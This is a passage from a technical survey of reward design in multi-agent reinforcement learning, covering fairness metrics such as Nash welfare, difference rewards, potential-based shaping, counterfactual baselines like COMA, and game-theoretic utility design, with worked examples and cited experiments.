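The total and Nash welfare belong to a family of scores called $\alpha$-fairness, which *FairDICE* (2025) uses to balance total return against fairness. The score is the sum of $R_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over the agents. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the total return. At $\alpha = 1$ each term becomes $\log R_i$, which gives the same ranking as Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest return matters. In the example, the equal group overtakes the group with 40, 4, 4 and 2 at an $\alpha$ of about 0.3, so even a mild aversion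 to inequality is enough to reverse the ranking.

*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing Nash welfare. When it is maximised, no change could help one agent without hurting another. Changing the units of every return leaves the best outcome unchanged. It also penalises inequality more gently than a score based only on the worst-off agent's return. Rescaling a single agent's returns doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes either. If one agent values apples twice as highly as the others do, its return doubles in every outcome, so the product of the returns doubles too and the ranking stays the same. With a plain total, the same rescaling can change the ranking.

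In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2022) proposes four axioms that a fair objective should satisfy when one policy serves several people with different rewards, and proves that only Nash welfare satisfies them all. This result is decisive only for a designer who accepts all four axioms. Mandal also proves that, when the objective is Nash welfare, regret (the reward lost while learning) has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of people.

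Zero and negative returns cause a more practical problem. If one agent's return is zero, the product is zero, however well the others do. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtract 1 afterwards. In a game where some agents must lose a point, they add a further 5 to every return. A large shift makes inequality count less. If a designer adds 100 to each return in the worked example and subtracts it afterwards, the unequal group gets 11.5 and the equal group still gets 10, so the unequal group ranks higher again.

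### Multiplying the total by equality

A designer who wants a harvest that is both large and evenly shared can multiply the total harvest by a measure of equality. The product depends on percentage changes in each, so a rise of about 11% in equality offsets a 10% fall in the total. With a weighted sum, the designer would have to decide how many apples a point of equality is worth.

Multiplying the total by equality turns out to be the same as giving each agent's return a weight that depends on its rank. If $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest return and $R_{(N)}$ the highest, then

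$$E\sum_{i} R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{2N + 1 - 2k}{N}\, R_{(k)}.$$

For four agents, the weights are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, from poorest to richest. The unequal group scores $1.75 \times 2 + 1.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 40 = 21.5$, as in the table. Up to a constant, this score is a case of generalised Gini welfare, a weighted sum that never gives a richer agent more weight than a poorer one. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists generalised Gini welfare among the popular fairness measures, along with Nash welfare and the lowest return.

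With these weights, a unit for the poorest of four agents is worth seven units for the richest, whether the poorest has 2 or 200. Nash welfare has no fixed exchange rate, because an extra unit raises Nash welfare more when it goes to an agent who has less. That is why the outcome with returns of 20, 20, 20 and 0 has the highest product of total and equality in the table but a Nash welfare of zero. A designer who wants to rule out leaving any agent with nothing therefore can't rely on the product of total and equality.

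Scoring simulated economies by equality times productivity has changed which tax policy ranks highest. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a planner sets taxes for a group of agents, both trained by reinforcement learning. Compared with a free market, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The free market therefore scores higher on productivity alone, but the taxes score about 31% higher on the product. In a later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), a tax schedule from economic theory always beat the US federal schedule on a utilitarian score, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

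### A reversal in trained agents

Mohamed and colleagues found a reversal like the one in the worked example among agents playing the river-cleaning game Clean Up. Five agents learned independently, and the experimenters tied each agent's reward to the others' results in various ways. They trained each configuration eight times from scratch. Three of the configurations show the pattern:

| What each agent's reward contained | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
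|---|---|---|---|
| Its own apples only | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Also a share in the others' average results | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Also a penalty for inequality, based on its own estimates of the others' results | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The group with 1,530 apples had split into eaters and cleaners. Its richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In the group with 1,353 apples, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

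The difference in totals is uncertain, since the 95% intervals overlap (1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93), but the difference in Nash welfare is far larger than its margin of error. The pattern also extends beyond this pair of groups. Among the settings the experimenters picked for their totals, the four with the largest totals all had a Nash welfare below 90.

The two scores agree over much of the range. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings for five agents and found that agents in the more productive settings generally also shared better, because the alternative was that no agent ate. The settings diverged only above about 1,000 apples, where agents kept sharing in some settings and some agents were left with little in others. A designer whose group has collapsed can therefore start with almost any sensible score, but the choice becomes important once the group is productive.

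Nash welfare also needs careful interpretation. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of the commons game, the highest Nash welfare came from a control in which each agent received a rescaled version of its own reward and no information about the others, so a high score there is not evidence of cooperation. Each hit from the beam took away 50 points in that version, and the formula counts any negative return as zero, so an agent with a return of −1,000 lowers the score no more than an agent with a return of zero.

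The score also depends on the period over which the designer measures returns. If two agents alternate between earning 10 and earning nothing, so that only one earns in each episode, equality is 0.5 in each episode but 1 over any two consecutive episodes. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing Nash welfare, so that a group whose agents take turns at a job that lowers their own return scores higher than a group where the same agents always do it.

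### Equal in what?

Using the equality metric means assuming that a difference in returns is a difference in treatment. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when agents have different roles or abilities. In its example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds 5 years to any sentence. If both stay silent, the first-time offender gets 1 year and the repeat offender gets 6. If the repeat offender betrays a silent partner, the repeat offender gets 5 years and the partner gets 3. The sentences are closer together after the betrayal, so a score for raw equality would be higher. The paper warns that agents with lower rewards may therefore learn to defect.

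They propose to locate each result within the agent's own range before comparing:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a running measure of how well agent $i$ is doing, and the minimum and maximum are its lowest and highest values so far. Rescaling the possible prison sentences this way gives each prisoner 0.67 if both stay silent. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer gets 1 and the victim gets 0.

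This corrects the perverse incentive, but it also removes the extra 5 years from the comparison, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the longer sentence is itself unfair. A range based on experience can also mislead, because an agent that has never done well has a low maximum and can seem to be doing well when it gets very little. Mohamed and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they made an apple worth 2 to two of five agents and 1 to the rest. All five ate about the same number of apples, but those two ended with about twice the return of the others. Whether that group is equal depends on whether the designer counts apples or rewards.

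### Describing the behaviour in logic

Some goals are easier to state as a condition than as a quantity. For example, a designer may want a team to do the steps of a task in the right order, or to finish it without breaking anything. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) automatically turn such conditions into rewards in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

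A reward machine is a small diagram of states with arrows between them. Events in the environment move the machine from state to state, and each arrow has a reward. Because the current state reflects what has happened so far, the same action can earn a reward late in a task and nothing at the start. In earlier work on teams, people had to supply the machine.

The main example is a 10 by 10 grid with three agents, three coloured walls and a goal that agent 1 has to reach. Agent 1 presses a yellow button, which lowers a wall for agent 2. Agent 2 then presses a green button to let agent 3 through, and agents 2 and 3 press a red button together to open the way to the goal. The designer writes only

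$$\langle\langle \text{all agents} \rangle\rangle\ \top\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{Goal}.$$

This is a formula of alternating-time temporal logic, a language for describing what groups of agents can bring about. The double brackets mean that the agents together have a strategy, and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". $\top$ is a condition that always holds, so the formula doesn't restrict how the team gets to the goal. Replacing it with "nothing is broken" would add a safety rule.

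A program called a model checker then searches for a strategy that makes the formula true with each agent acting only on what it can observe. The steps of that strategy become the states of a machine for the whole team, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. To get each agent's machine, the method merges the states that the agent can't tell apart. Agent 1 does not see the green button, so the states before and after someone presses it become one state. Each agent then trains separately with its own machine and learns the detailed movements by trial and error.

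Varricchione and colleagues prove that the individual machines, taken together, give the same rewards as the team machine whenever events follow the strategy. They also bound the team's chance of success. If $V_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ completes its part and $V$ the probability that the team completes the task, then

$$\max\{0,\ V_1 + \cdots + V_n - (n-1)\} \le V \le \min\{V_1, \dots, V_n\}.$$

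If every agent is certain to do its part, the team is certain to succeed. The guarantee weakens quickly when agents are less than certain to do so. If each agent has a 95% chance of doing its part, the lower bound on the team's chance of success is 85% for three agents, 50% for ten and zero for 25. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents will learn their parts.

The method requires the designer to supply a simplified model of the environment. The model must have finitely many states and fixed consequences for each joint action, and it must record what each agent can observe. It can leave out distances and movements, but for every step in the model, some joint policy must eventually bring about the next state from any real situation that matches the current one. Varricchione and colleagues call such a model a safe abstraction and acknowledge that a useful one may not exist. If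 the formula is false in the model, the method produces no machine.

In tests, the automatic machines worked about as well as those from earlier work. In a pursuit game with continuous movement, two agents trained this way learned to catch their targets, while a pair trained centrally on the same team rewards, without machines, never completed the task. The search for a strategy can be slow, and took 23 hours for a team of 25. The machine also commits the agents to a single strategy. In an office task that involved collecting both coffee and mail, the machine required them to collect the mail first, although either order would have worked.

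The method covers only teams with a shared goal, and its formulas are either true or false. A designer could write a formula to require that no patch of apples ever runs out, but not to seek the largest harvest or the fairest split possible within that limit. Logic therefore suits a team with a task to complete better than a population sharing a resource.

### Goals that resist a fixed number

People can dispute the goal behind any of these scores, a limit that Caftory and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. But a designer can't avoid choosing, because training on any reward favours some outcomes over others. The danger is that few people will notice the value judgment in the formula. Hardly anyone would guess that multiplying the total by equality makes a gain for the poorest of four agents count seven times as much as the same gain for the richest.

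If one outcome is better than another for every agent, then the total, the total times equality and Nash welfare all rank it higher, so the dispute is also limited to cases where some agents gain and others lose. In those cases, a designer can at least compute several scores, publish them and show which agents lose. This does not produce agreement, but it lets people argue about two agents doing 96% of the cleaning instead of the exponent in a formula.

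Changing the goal mostly means extra work. Caftory and colleagues use the same training procedure for every metric and retrain the network that supplies the rewards when the metric changes. Varricchione and colleagues can compute new machines from a new formula, as long as the model of the environment is still accurate. With both methods, someone has to notice that the old goal no longer fits.

### Who may choose the score

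The owner of a group of robots can settle such questions. But choosing a score for people means deciding whose losses are acceptable, and being able to compute the score gives nobody the right to decide that. If the five agents in Clean Up were workers, an employer who maximised the total would have two of them clean the river so that the others could eat, and those two could reasonably ask who had agreed to this. Caftory and colleagues warn that their techniques could help someone manipulate populations or advance a harmful agenda, and they call for safeguards, transparency and oversight.

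Caftory and colleagues reply that social media platforms already shape how large numbers of people behave, because their algorithms optimise for engagement, meaning users' attention and activity. They argue that optimising for explicit goals that people can interpret, such as welfare, fairness or sustainability, would be an advance on this.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the alternative is to leave people alone. A platform that ranks what its users see already does so by some objective, and users and regulators can criticise a published objective more easily than a hidden one. But the reply only compares goals, while the objection is about the authority to steer people. A company that steers its users towards engagement without their agreement would still lack that agreement if it switched to fairness, and it would still decide what fairness meant. A worthier goal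 could even make matters worse if the company used it to excuse more intrusive steering. Legitimacy would have to come from outside the formula, for instance from a law, a vote or a real option to leave, and Caftory and colleagues do not claim that their method provides any of these.

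## Deriving each agent's reward from the group score

The simplest way to turn a system-level objective into rewards is the team reward, which gives every agent the group score itself. But each agent's reward then depends mostly on what the other agents did. This problem gets worse as groups grow, and it also occurs when developers train teams of language models on one shared reward. Around 2000, Wolpert, Tumer and several colleagues at NASA looked for rewards that are as well aligned with the group score as the team reward but easier to learn from. Their main solution was the difference reward, which subtracts from the group score a part that the agent's own action could not have changed.

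### A road that works best with five users

Suppose twelve agents each decide whether to use a road. Every user gets a payoff of $10 - n$, where $n$ is the number of users, because each car slows down all the others. Agents that stay at home get nothing. The group score is the total,

$$G(n) = n(10 - n),$$

which reaches its maximum of 25 when five agents use the road.

If the designer rewards each agent with its own payoff, an agent that joins $m$ others on the road gets $9 - m$. An agent therefore gains by joining if fewer than nine others are there, and with exactly nine it makes no difference to the agent. Nine or ten agents end up on the road, giving a total payoff of 9 or 0 respectively. Each agent that joins lowers every other user's payoff by 1, but its own reward doesn't include this loss.

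The difference reward puts the cost back in. Each agent now gets the total minus what the total would have been without it. An agent at home gets 0, and a user gets

$$n(10 - n) - (n - 1)(11 - n) = 11 - 2n.$$

Under the new reward, the fifth user gets 1 and a sixth would get −1, so five agents use the road and the total is 25. The reward equals the user's own payoff minus the $n - 1$ that the user takes from the others' payoffs, and a toll of $n - 1$ would have the same effect on drivers.

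### Factored rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if a change in one agent's action raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the group score. With $g_i$ for agent $i$'s reward and $\vec{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else, the condition is

$$g_i(a_i', \vec{a}_{-i}) \ge g_i(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) \iff G(a_i', \vec{a}_{-i}) \ge G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}).$$

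A driver's own payoff fails this test. With five to eight others on the road, joining raises the agent's payoff and lowers the total. The team reward passes trivially, because $g_i$ and $G$ are the same. So does every difference reward, which has the form $g_i = G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) - D(\vec{a}_{-i})$. The proof takes two lines:

$$g_i(a_i', \vec{a}_{-i}) - g_i(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) = \big[G(a_i', \vec{a}_{-i}) - D(\vec{a}_{-i})\big] - \big[G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) - D(\vec{a}_{-i})\big]$$

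$$= G(a_i', \vec{a}_{-i}) - G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term $D$ can have any value, even a badly wrong one, as long as it does not depend on agent $i$'s own action.

*Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) extends the argument to several scores, such as harvest and peace. If the designer computes a separate difference for each score, each difference ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the corresponding score.

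A weaker condition requires only that any change which raises every agent's reward also raises the group score. Rewards that add up to the group score always meet this condition, but Wolpert and colleagues point out that such a system can still quickly sink to a minimum of the group score. The drivers' own payoffs, for example, add up to $n(10 - n)$, yet they leave the total at 9 or 0 instead of 25. The condition isn't enough because agents change their actions one at a time, and it doesn't cover a change that helps one agent and hurts the rest.

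### Learnability and the choice of what to subtract

The team reward and the difference reward favour the same actions, so in theory both put five agents on the road. They differ in how much experience an agent needs to find this out. Wolpert and colleagues measure this by learnability, which compares how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own action with how strongly it responds to everyone else's. A later version, in simplified form, is

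$$\Lambda = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a_i']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{variance of } g_i \text{ caused by the others, averaged over } i\text{'s actions}}}.$$

There are two classic choices of the subtracted term. The wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film, replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, $c_i$:

$$\text{WLU}_i = G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) - G(c_i, \vec{a}_{-i}).$$

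On the road, $c_i$ was staying at home. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average score over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the probabilities in its policy:

$$\text{AU}_i = G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, G(b, \vec{a}_{-i}).$$

A difference reward that subtracts the group score averaged over the agent's possible actions measures how much better the agent did than its own average action. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari report in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that subtracting this average gives the highest learnability of any difference reward, under approximations that are usually mild.

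The road shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all twelve agents are still choosing by tossing a fair coin. On average 5.5 others are then on the road, so joining lowers the expected total by 2. With $m$ others on the road, the rewards are:

| Reward | If the agent joins | If it stays at home | Average variance | Learnability | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | $9 - m$ | $0$ | 1.4 | 2.98 | no |
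| Team reward | $(m+1)(9-m)$ | $m(10-m)$ | 27.5 | 0.38 | yes |
| Wonderful life utility | $9 - 2m$ | $0$ | 5.5 | 0.85 | yes |
| Aristocrat utility | $(9-2m)/2$ | $-(9-2m)/2$ | 2.75 | 1.21 | yes |

An agent that compares its average reward from joining with its average from staying at home needs about five times as many trials under the team reward as under the wonderful life utility, and ten times as many as under the aristocrat utility. The agent's own payoff is easier to learn from than any of these rewards, but it is not factored, so the agent learns to join when it should stay at home.

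The experimental results mostly match this ranking. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one faulty measuring device and let it decide whether to include the device in a group whose errors should cancel out. With 100 agents, those that learned from the team reward did poorly, a simple random search did better, and those that learned from the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat the search by up to a factor of twenty.

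Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested the wonderful life utility on packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, with one agent choosing the bin for each item. After 200 steps, 72% of the runs with this utility were within one bin of the best result, compared with none of the runs that used the team reward and the same learning method.

### A bar with 168 customers

The best-known test uses a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people want to visit a bar only when it isn't crowded. In the version by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the group score. This amount is highest at six visitors and falls almost to zero in a large crowd. There are four times as many agents as the 42 needed to put six on every night.

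Each agent kept an estimate of the reward from each night, adjusted it after every visit and usually chose a night with a high estimate. The researchers compared an equal share of the night's value, the team reward and the wonderful life utility, with 50 runs of each. In a typical example, after 2,000 weeks, the outcomes were:

| Reward | Average group score | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 | spread evenly over the week |
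| Team reward | 6.01 | in between |
| Wonderful life utility | 13.05 | 6 agents on each of six nights, 132 on the other |

With the equal share, the score got worse as the agents learned. The team reward reached the optimum after 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the wonderful life utility took. When only one night counted towards the score, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful life utility. The researchers attributed the difference to learnability, which was about 11 times higher with the wonderful life utility. The wonderful life utility was also easier to compute, since an agent needed to know only how many others had come on its own night, while the team reward depended on attendance on all seven nights.

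The highest-scoring outcome sends 132 agents to a severely overcrowded night so that 36 others can enjoy the rest of the week. A score that counted equality would rank it lower. The difference reward leads agents to raise the group score, as its designers intended, and it will do so just as efficiently when the score is poorly chosen.

*Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, a follow-up by Wolpert and Tumer, shows that being factored is not enough to make a difference reward useful. They tested different fixed actions in the subtracted term with 60 agents. Subtracting the score with the agent at home worked well. Subtracting the score with the agent's attendance spread over the week like an average visitor's worked best, close to the optimum. Subtracting the score with the agent present on all seven nights did as badly as the team reward. When they changed the game so that each agent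 attended six nights a week, the seven-night action did as well as the average one because the two were now nearly the same. The average action requires attendance figures for the whole week, so a designer whose agents see only their own night may have to accept slower learning with the at-home action.

### When one agent's action moves the others

The proof that difference rewards are factored assumes that the other agents' actions stay fixed when agent $i$ changes its own, which isn't true in many groups. Suppose three agents are already driving on the road, and a fourth agent has two followers who always copy it. If this leader joins, six agents use the road and the total rises from 21 to 24. But the leader's difference reward compares six users with five, which gives $24 - 25 = -1$, while staying at home gives 0. The leader therefore stays at home, and the total is 3 lower than if it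 had joined. Subtracting the score without the leader and both followers gives $24 - 21 = 3$, which correctly rewards the leader for joining.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer built a case like this in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They changed the bar problem so that each leader had two followers who had to attend on the same night as the leader, and chose the payoffs so that leaders who maximised their own wonderful life rewards would minimise the group score. Over 50 runs, agents with individual rewards started badly and got worse, and grouping them randomly in threes with a shared reward hardly helped.

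The researchers then had a program check which agents' past choices were related and regroup the agents so that each leader shared a reward with its followers. Regrouping at week 500 made the score jump to the optimum. With randomly generated payoffs, regrouping at week 2,000 caused a short dip and then the same recovery. The result is encouraging, but the program was given the group size of three in advance, and the followers copied their leaders perfectly, which is about the easiest dependence to detect.

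The commons game has the same problem spread out over time. If the group score at each step is the number of apples eaten, and the agent's fixed action is to stand still, then its difference reward at that step is normally the number of apples it eats itself. This reward led twelve independent learners to strip the map. It leaves out the apples that never grow back, because the subtracted term is calculated from the same map. To include them, a designer would have to rerun the whole episode without the agent.

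Wolpert and colleagues avoid the rerun in their theorem by setting everything the agent's action affects, including later states of other agents, to a fixed value. This requires knowing what the action affects, but not what would have happened otherwise. In a group where everyone soon affects everyone else, however, this fixes everything, so the difference reward is just the team reward minus a constant.

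### Outcomes that no agent can improve alone

Even with independent agents and a perfect difference reward, a group can settle on a suboptimal outcome. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The group scores 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. When both choose B, an agent that switches alone lowers the score from 6 to 0, so it loses 6 under the team reward. It also loses 6 under a difference reward, because the subtracted term doesn't change when the agent switches. Both choosing B is therefore a Nash equilibrium under either reward.

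In general, the two rewards have the same equilibria, because they change by the same amount whenever one agent changes its action. These equilibria are the outcomes that no single agent can improve. Tumer and Wolpert note that their method guarantees a maximum over changes by one agent at a time, but not over changes that several agents make together. In the road example, this limitation does no harm because every stable outcome has exactly five users.

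The equilibrium two learners reach depends on what they expect of each other. In the example, choosing A is better for an agent only if the other chooses A more than three-eighths of the time. A pair that starts out choosing mostly B will keep doing so.

### Rewarding progress without changing the equilibria

A designer who knows which outcome is better can try to guide learners towards it. The obvious way is to add a bonus for promising steps, but bonuses can change what the agents want. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which reflects how promising it looks. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ then receives an extra reward of

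$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is its usual discount factor. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that everything cancels except the start:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Potential-based reward shaping changes an agent's return by an amount that its policy can't influence. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to prove that shaping any number of agents' rewards this way leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Mannion and colleagues note that in episodes of fixed length, the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode.

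Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem on a game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a branch where both agents then have to pick the same action. If they match they get 10, and if they don't they lose 10. Matching is the best outcome, but a learner whose partner still acts at random does better on the safe branch. Each setting ran 100 times:

| Extra reward | Where the agents ended up |
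|---|---|
| None | matching in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching | matching in 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatching | the safe branch, never matching |
| Plain bonus for mismatching | mismatching |

The potential that favoured mismatching kept the agents from ever settling on the best outcome. However, it could only push them to the other equilibrium, because they lost the bonus when they left the mismatched state. By contrast, the agents kept the plain bonus of 30, which outweighed the loss of 10 and made mismatching an equilibrium.

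Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with the single-agent case, where shaping can change how long learning takes but not the behaviour learned. With several agents, the behaviour may change too, but only to one they could have learned without shaping. Shaping can therefore help select among the outcomes of a good reward, but it cannot repair a bad reward. Shaping the drivers' own payoffs would still leave nine or ten of them on the road, because those equilibria remain.

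Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that changing the potential during learning preserves the equilibria, provided the shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. They tried potentials drawn at random on every visit, in a version of the same game where the safe branch gave a reward of 5. Agents without shaping found the best outcome in fewer than 10% of runs, and agents with random shaping found it more often. The random potentials contained no useful knowledge, so the improvement must have come from the extra exploration they caused.

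### Counterfactual baselines

Much of current deep reinforcement learning uses policy gradients, and the difference reward has a close relative there. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy to make actions more likely when a high return follows them:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,(\text{return} - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The number $b$, called a baseline, reduces noise. If it does not depend on $a_i$, it makes no difference to the average update, because its contribution is proportional to

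$$\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

This is the condition that made difference rewards factored, and a designer can use it in the same way.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced the standard method, COMA. During training, a network called a critic sees the whole state and everyone's actions and estimates $Q(s, \vec{a})$, the return that the group can expect. Each agent then learns from

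$$A_i(s, \vec{a}) = Q(s, \vec{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (b, \vec{a}_{-i})\big),$$

which is the aristocrat utility with the long-run return in place of the immediate score. On the road, where an episode is a single decision, the two are identical. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the difference comes from the learned critic, so the method needs no model of the environment. Once training is over, the agents act without the critic.

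In battles between small groups of units in the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster than other multi-agent methods with critics and performed better by the end of training. Its best runs were competitive with centralised controllers. Its inventors left large groups for later work because critics are harder to train with many agents. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on COMA's counterfactual baseline and describes such baselines as widely used.

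Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, think the critic is the weak point because it learns partly from its own estimates, which keep changing as the policies change. They suggest applying the aristocrat utility to the immediate reward and adding up the differences over the episode. If the designer doesn't know the reward function, a network can learn it from observed rewards, which is ordinary regression with a fixed target. They report clear gains over COMA and similar methods, particularly with more agents.

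But their convergence proof has a gap when an agent makes a series of decisions. It assumes the terms subtracted at later steps are independent of the agent's present action, but that action helps determine the later states. Each later difference averages to zero over the agent's own policy, whatever the agent did before, so on average the update reflects only the immediate effect of an action on the score. That may be good enough when good immediate choices also serve the group later, but in the commons game it would reward eating the last apple. COMA avoids this problem because $Q$ already includes the later rewards, but the critic has to learn them.

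A baseline can also make matters worse. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the team reward as the special case $b = 0$ and shows that the variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline. A well-chosen baseline lowers the variance, but one that overshoots the best value by enough makes it higher than subtracting nothing would. The bar agents had much the same problem when the subtracted term placed them at the bar every night, and they did no better.

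### Designing for the worst equilibrium

The methods so far keep the equilibria of either the team reward or some other reward. Researchers in game-theoretic utility design instead choose rewards for the equilibria they produce. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, judge a set of rewards by its price of anarchy, the group score at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score. Any algorithm that reaches an equilibrium therefore achieves at least this fraction of the best possible score. In the road example, the price of anarchy is 0 with private payoffs and 1 with difference rewards. In the game with group scores of 10, 6 or 0, it is 0.6 with either team or difference rewards.

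The first part of the same work, *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), argues that the approach is beneficial when the individual rewards differ from the system-level objective. In the two-agent game, for example, if the designer adds 7 to the reward of any agent that chooses A, an agent that switches to A from the outcome worth 6 gets 7 instead, so both end up choosing A and the price of anarchy rises to 1. The new reward isn't factored, since that first switch lowers the group score by 6. Here, giving up factoredness removes the bad equilibrium. But the designer had to know that A was the better choice, which in a larger problem is often what the agents are supposed to find out.

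In practice, designers look for a reward rule that does well across a whole class of games, not just one known game. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) gives one linear program that computes the exact price of anarchy of a given rule and another that finds the best rule, for any pattern of who can observe whom. When no agent can observe any other, the best rule is to give each agent its marginal contribution, which is the wonderful life utility with the agent absent. However, *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) finds a trade-off between the guarantees for the worst and best equilibria when agents try to cover as many valuable items as possible between them.

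Much of this literature requires that the rewards add up to the group score, a condition called budget balance, which makes sense when agents divide real money. Under this condition, several studies found that the best guarantee comes from the Shapley value, which gives each agent its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. The Shapley value is a poor choice on the road because all users are alike, so each gets an equal share of the total, $10 - n$, and nine or ten agents drive. Any other rule that divides the whole total equally among the users has the same result. The designer could instead give all twelve agents a twelfth of the total, including those at home, but this is the team reward divided by twelve. Difference rewards don't satisfy budget balance, since for five users they add up to 5, out of a total of 25.

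*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* calls it unwarranted to require that rewards in engineered systems add up to the group score, and shows that dropping this constraint improves performance. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) traces part of the constraint's appeal to a standard proof technique that gives its best guarantees when the constraint is met. This is misleading for a designer who can choose the rewards freely, because some rewards that add up to less than the group score have better guarantees than the technique can prove. Someone who owns twelve robots can ignore the constraint because the robots' rewards are only numbers in a program, but twelve firms sharing the proceeds of a fishery are bound by it unless somebody is willing to keep the surplus or cover the deficit.

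### When the designer has to estimate the score

The methods ask for different knowledge, and errors in that knowledge affect them differently:

| Method | What the designer needs | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | the score the group actually got | every agent learns to raise the wrong score |
| Wonderful life utility | also the score with the agent's action replaced | more noise, but still factored if the obtained score is real |
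| Aristocrat utility | also the score for each action the agent could have taken, and its policy | the same |
| Potential-based shaping | a guess at which states are promising | possibly a worse equilibrium, but no new ones |
| COMA | the long-run return for each action, which a critic learns | a wrong direction of learning, since both terms come from the critic |
| Utility design | the class of problems the agents may face | no guarantee outside that class |

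In the road example, the effect of a wrong estimate depends on which part of the difference reward uses it. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the total is $n(12 - n)$. If both terms come from this formula, a user's reward is $13 - 2n$, so six agents join and the real total is 24. If the designer measures the real total and uses the formula only for the subtracted term, an agent still gains from joining exactly when joining raises the real total, so five agents join.

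But when the other agents choose by coin toss, the error raises the average variance of this mixed reward to 27.5, the same as for the team reward, which cancels the whole advantage of subtracting a second term. Castellini and colleagues use the mixed form, with the observed reward as the first term and a learned network for the second, so a poor network slows learning more than it misdirects it.

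Another option is to evaluate the alternatives in a simulator, but the number of evaluations grows with the group. *Look Back* (2026) compares several methods in a game with one decision per episode and counts every evaluation, whether real or hypothetical. With $K$ agents, difference rewards need $1 + K$ evaluations per episode and COMA needs $1 + 20K$, or 61 and 1,201 for a group of 60. When only real interactions counted, the highest returns came from using a learned model to predict what would have happened under other actions. Such a model makes the difference reward practical when real trials must be limited, as long as its predictions are accurate enough to remove more noise than they add.

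## Giving agents a stake in each other's results

To compute a difference reward, a designer has to estimate what the group would have scored without the agent. The designer can avoid this by leaving each agent its own reward $r_i$ and adding a term $F_i$ that depends on the other agents:

$$u_i = r_i + F_i.$$

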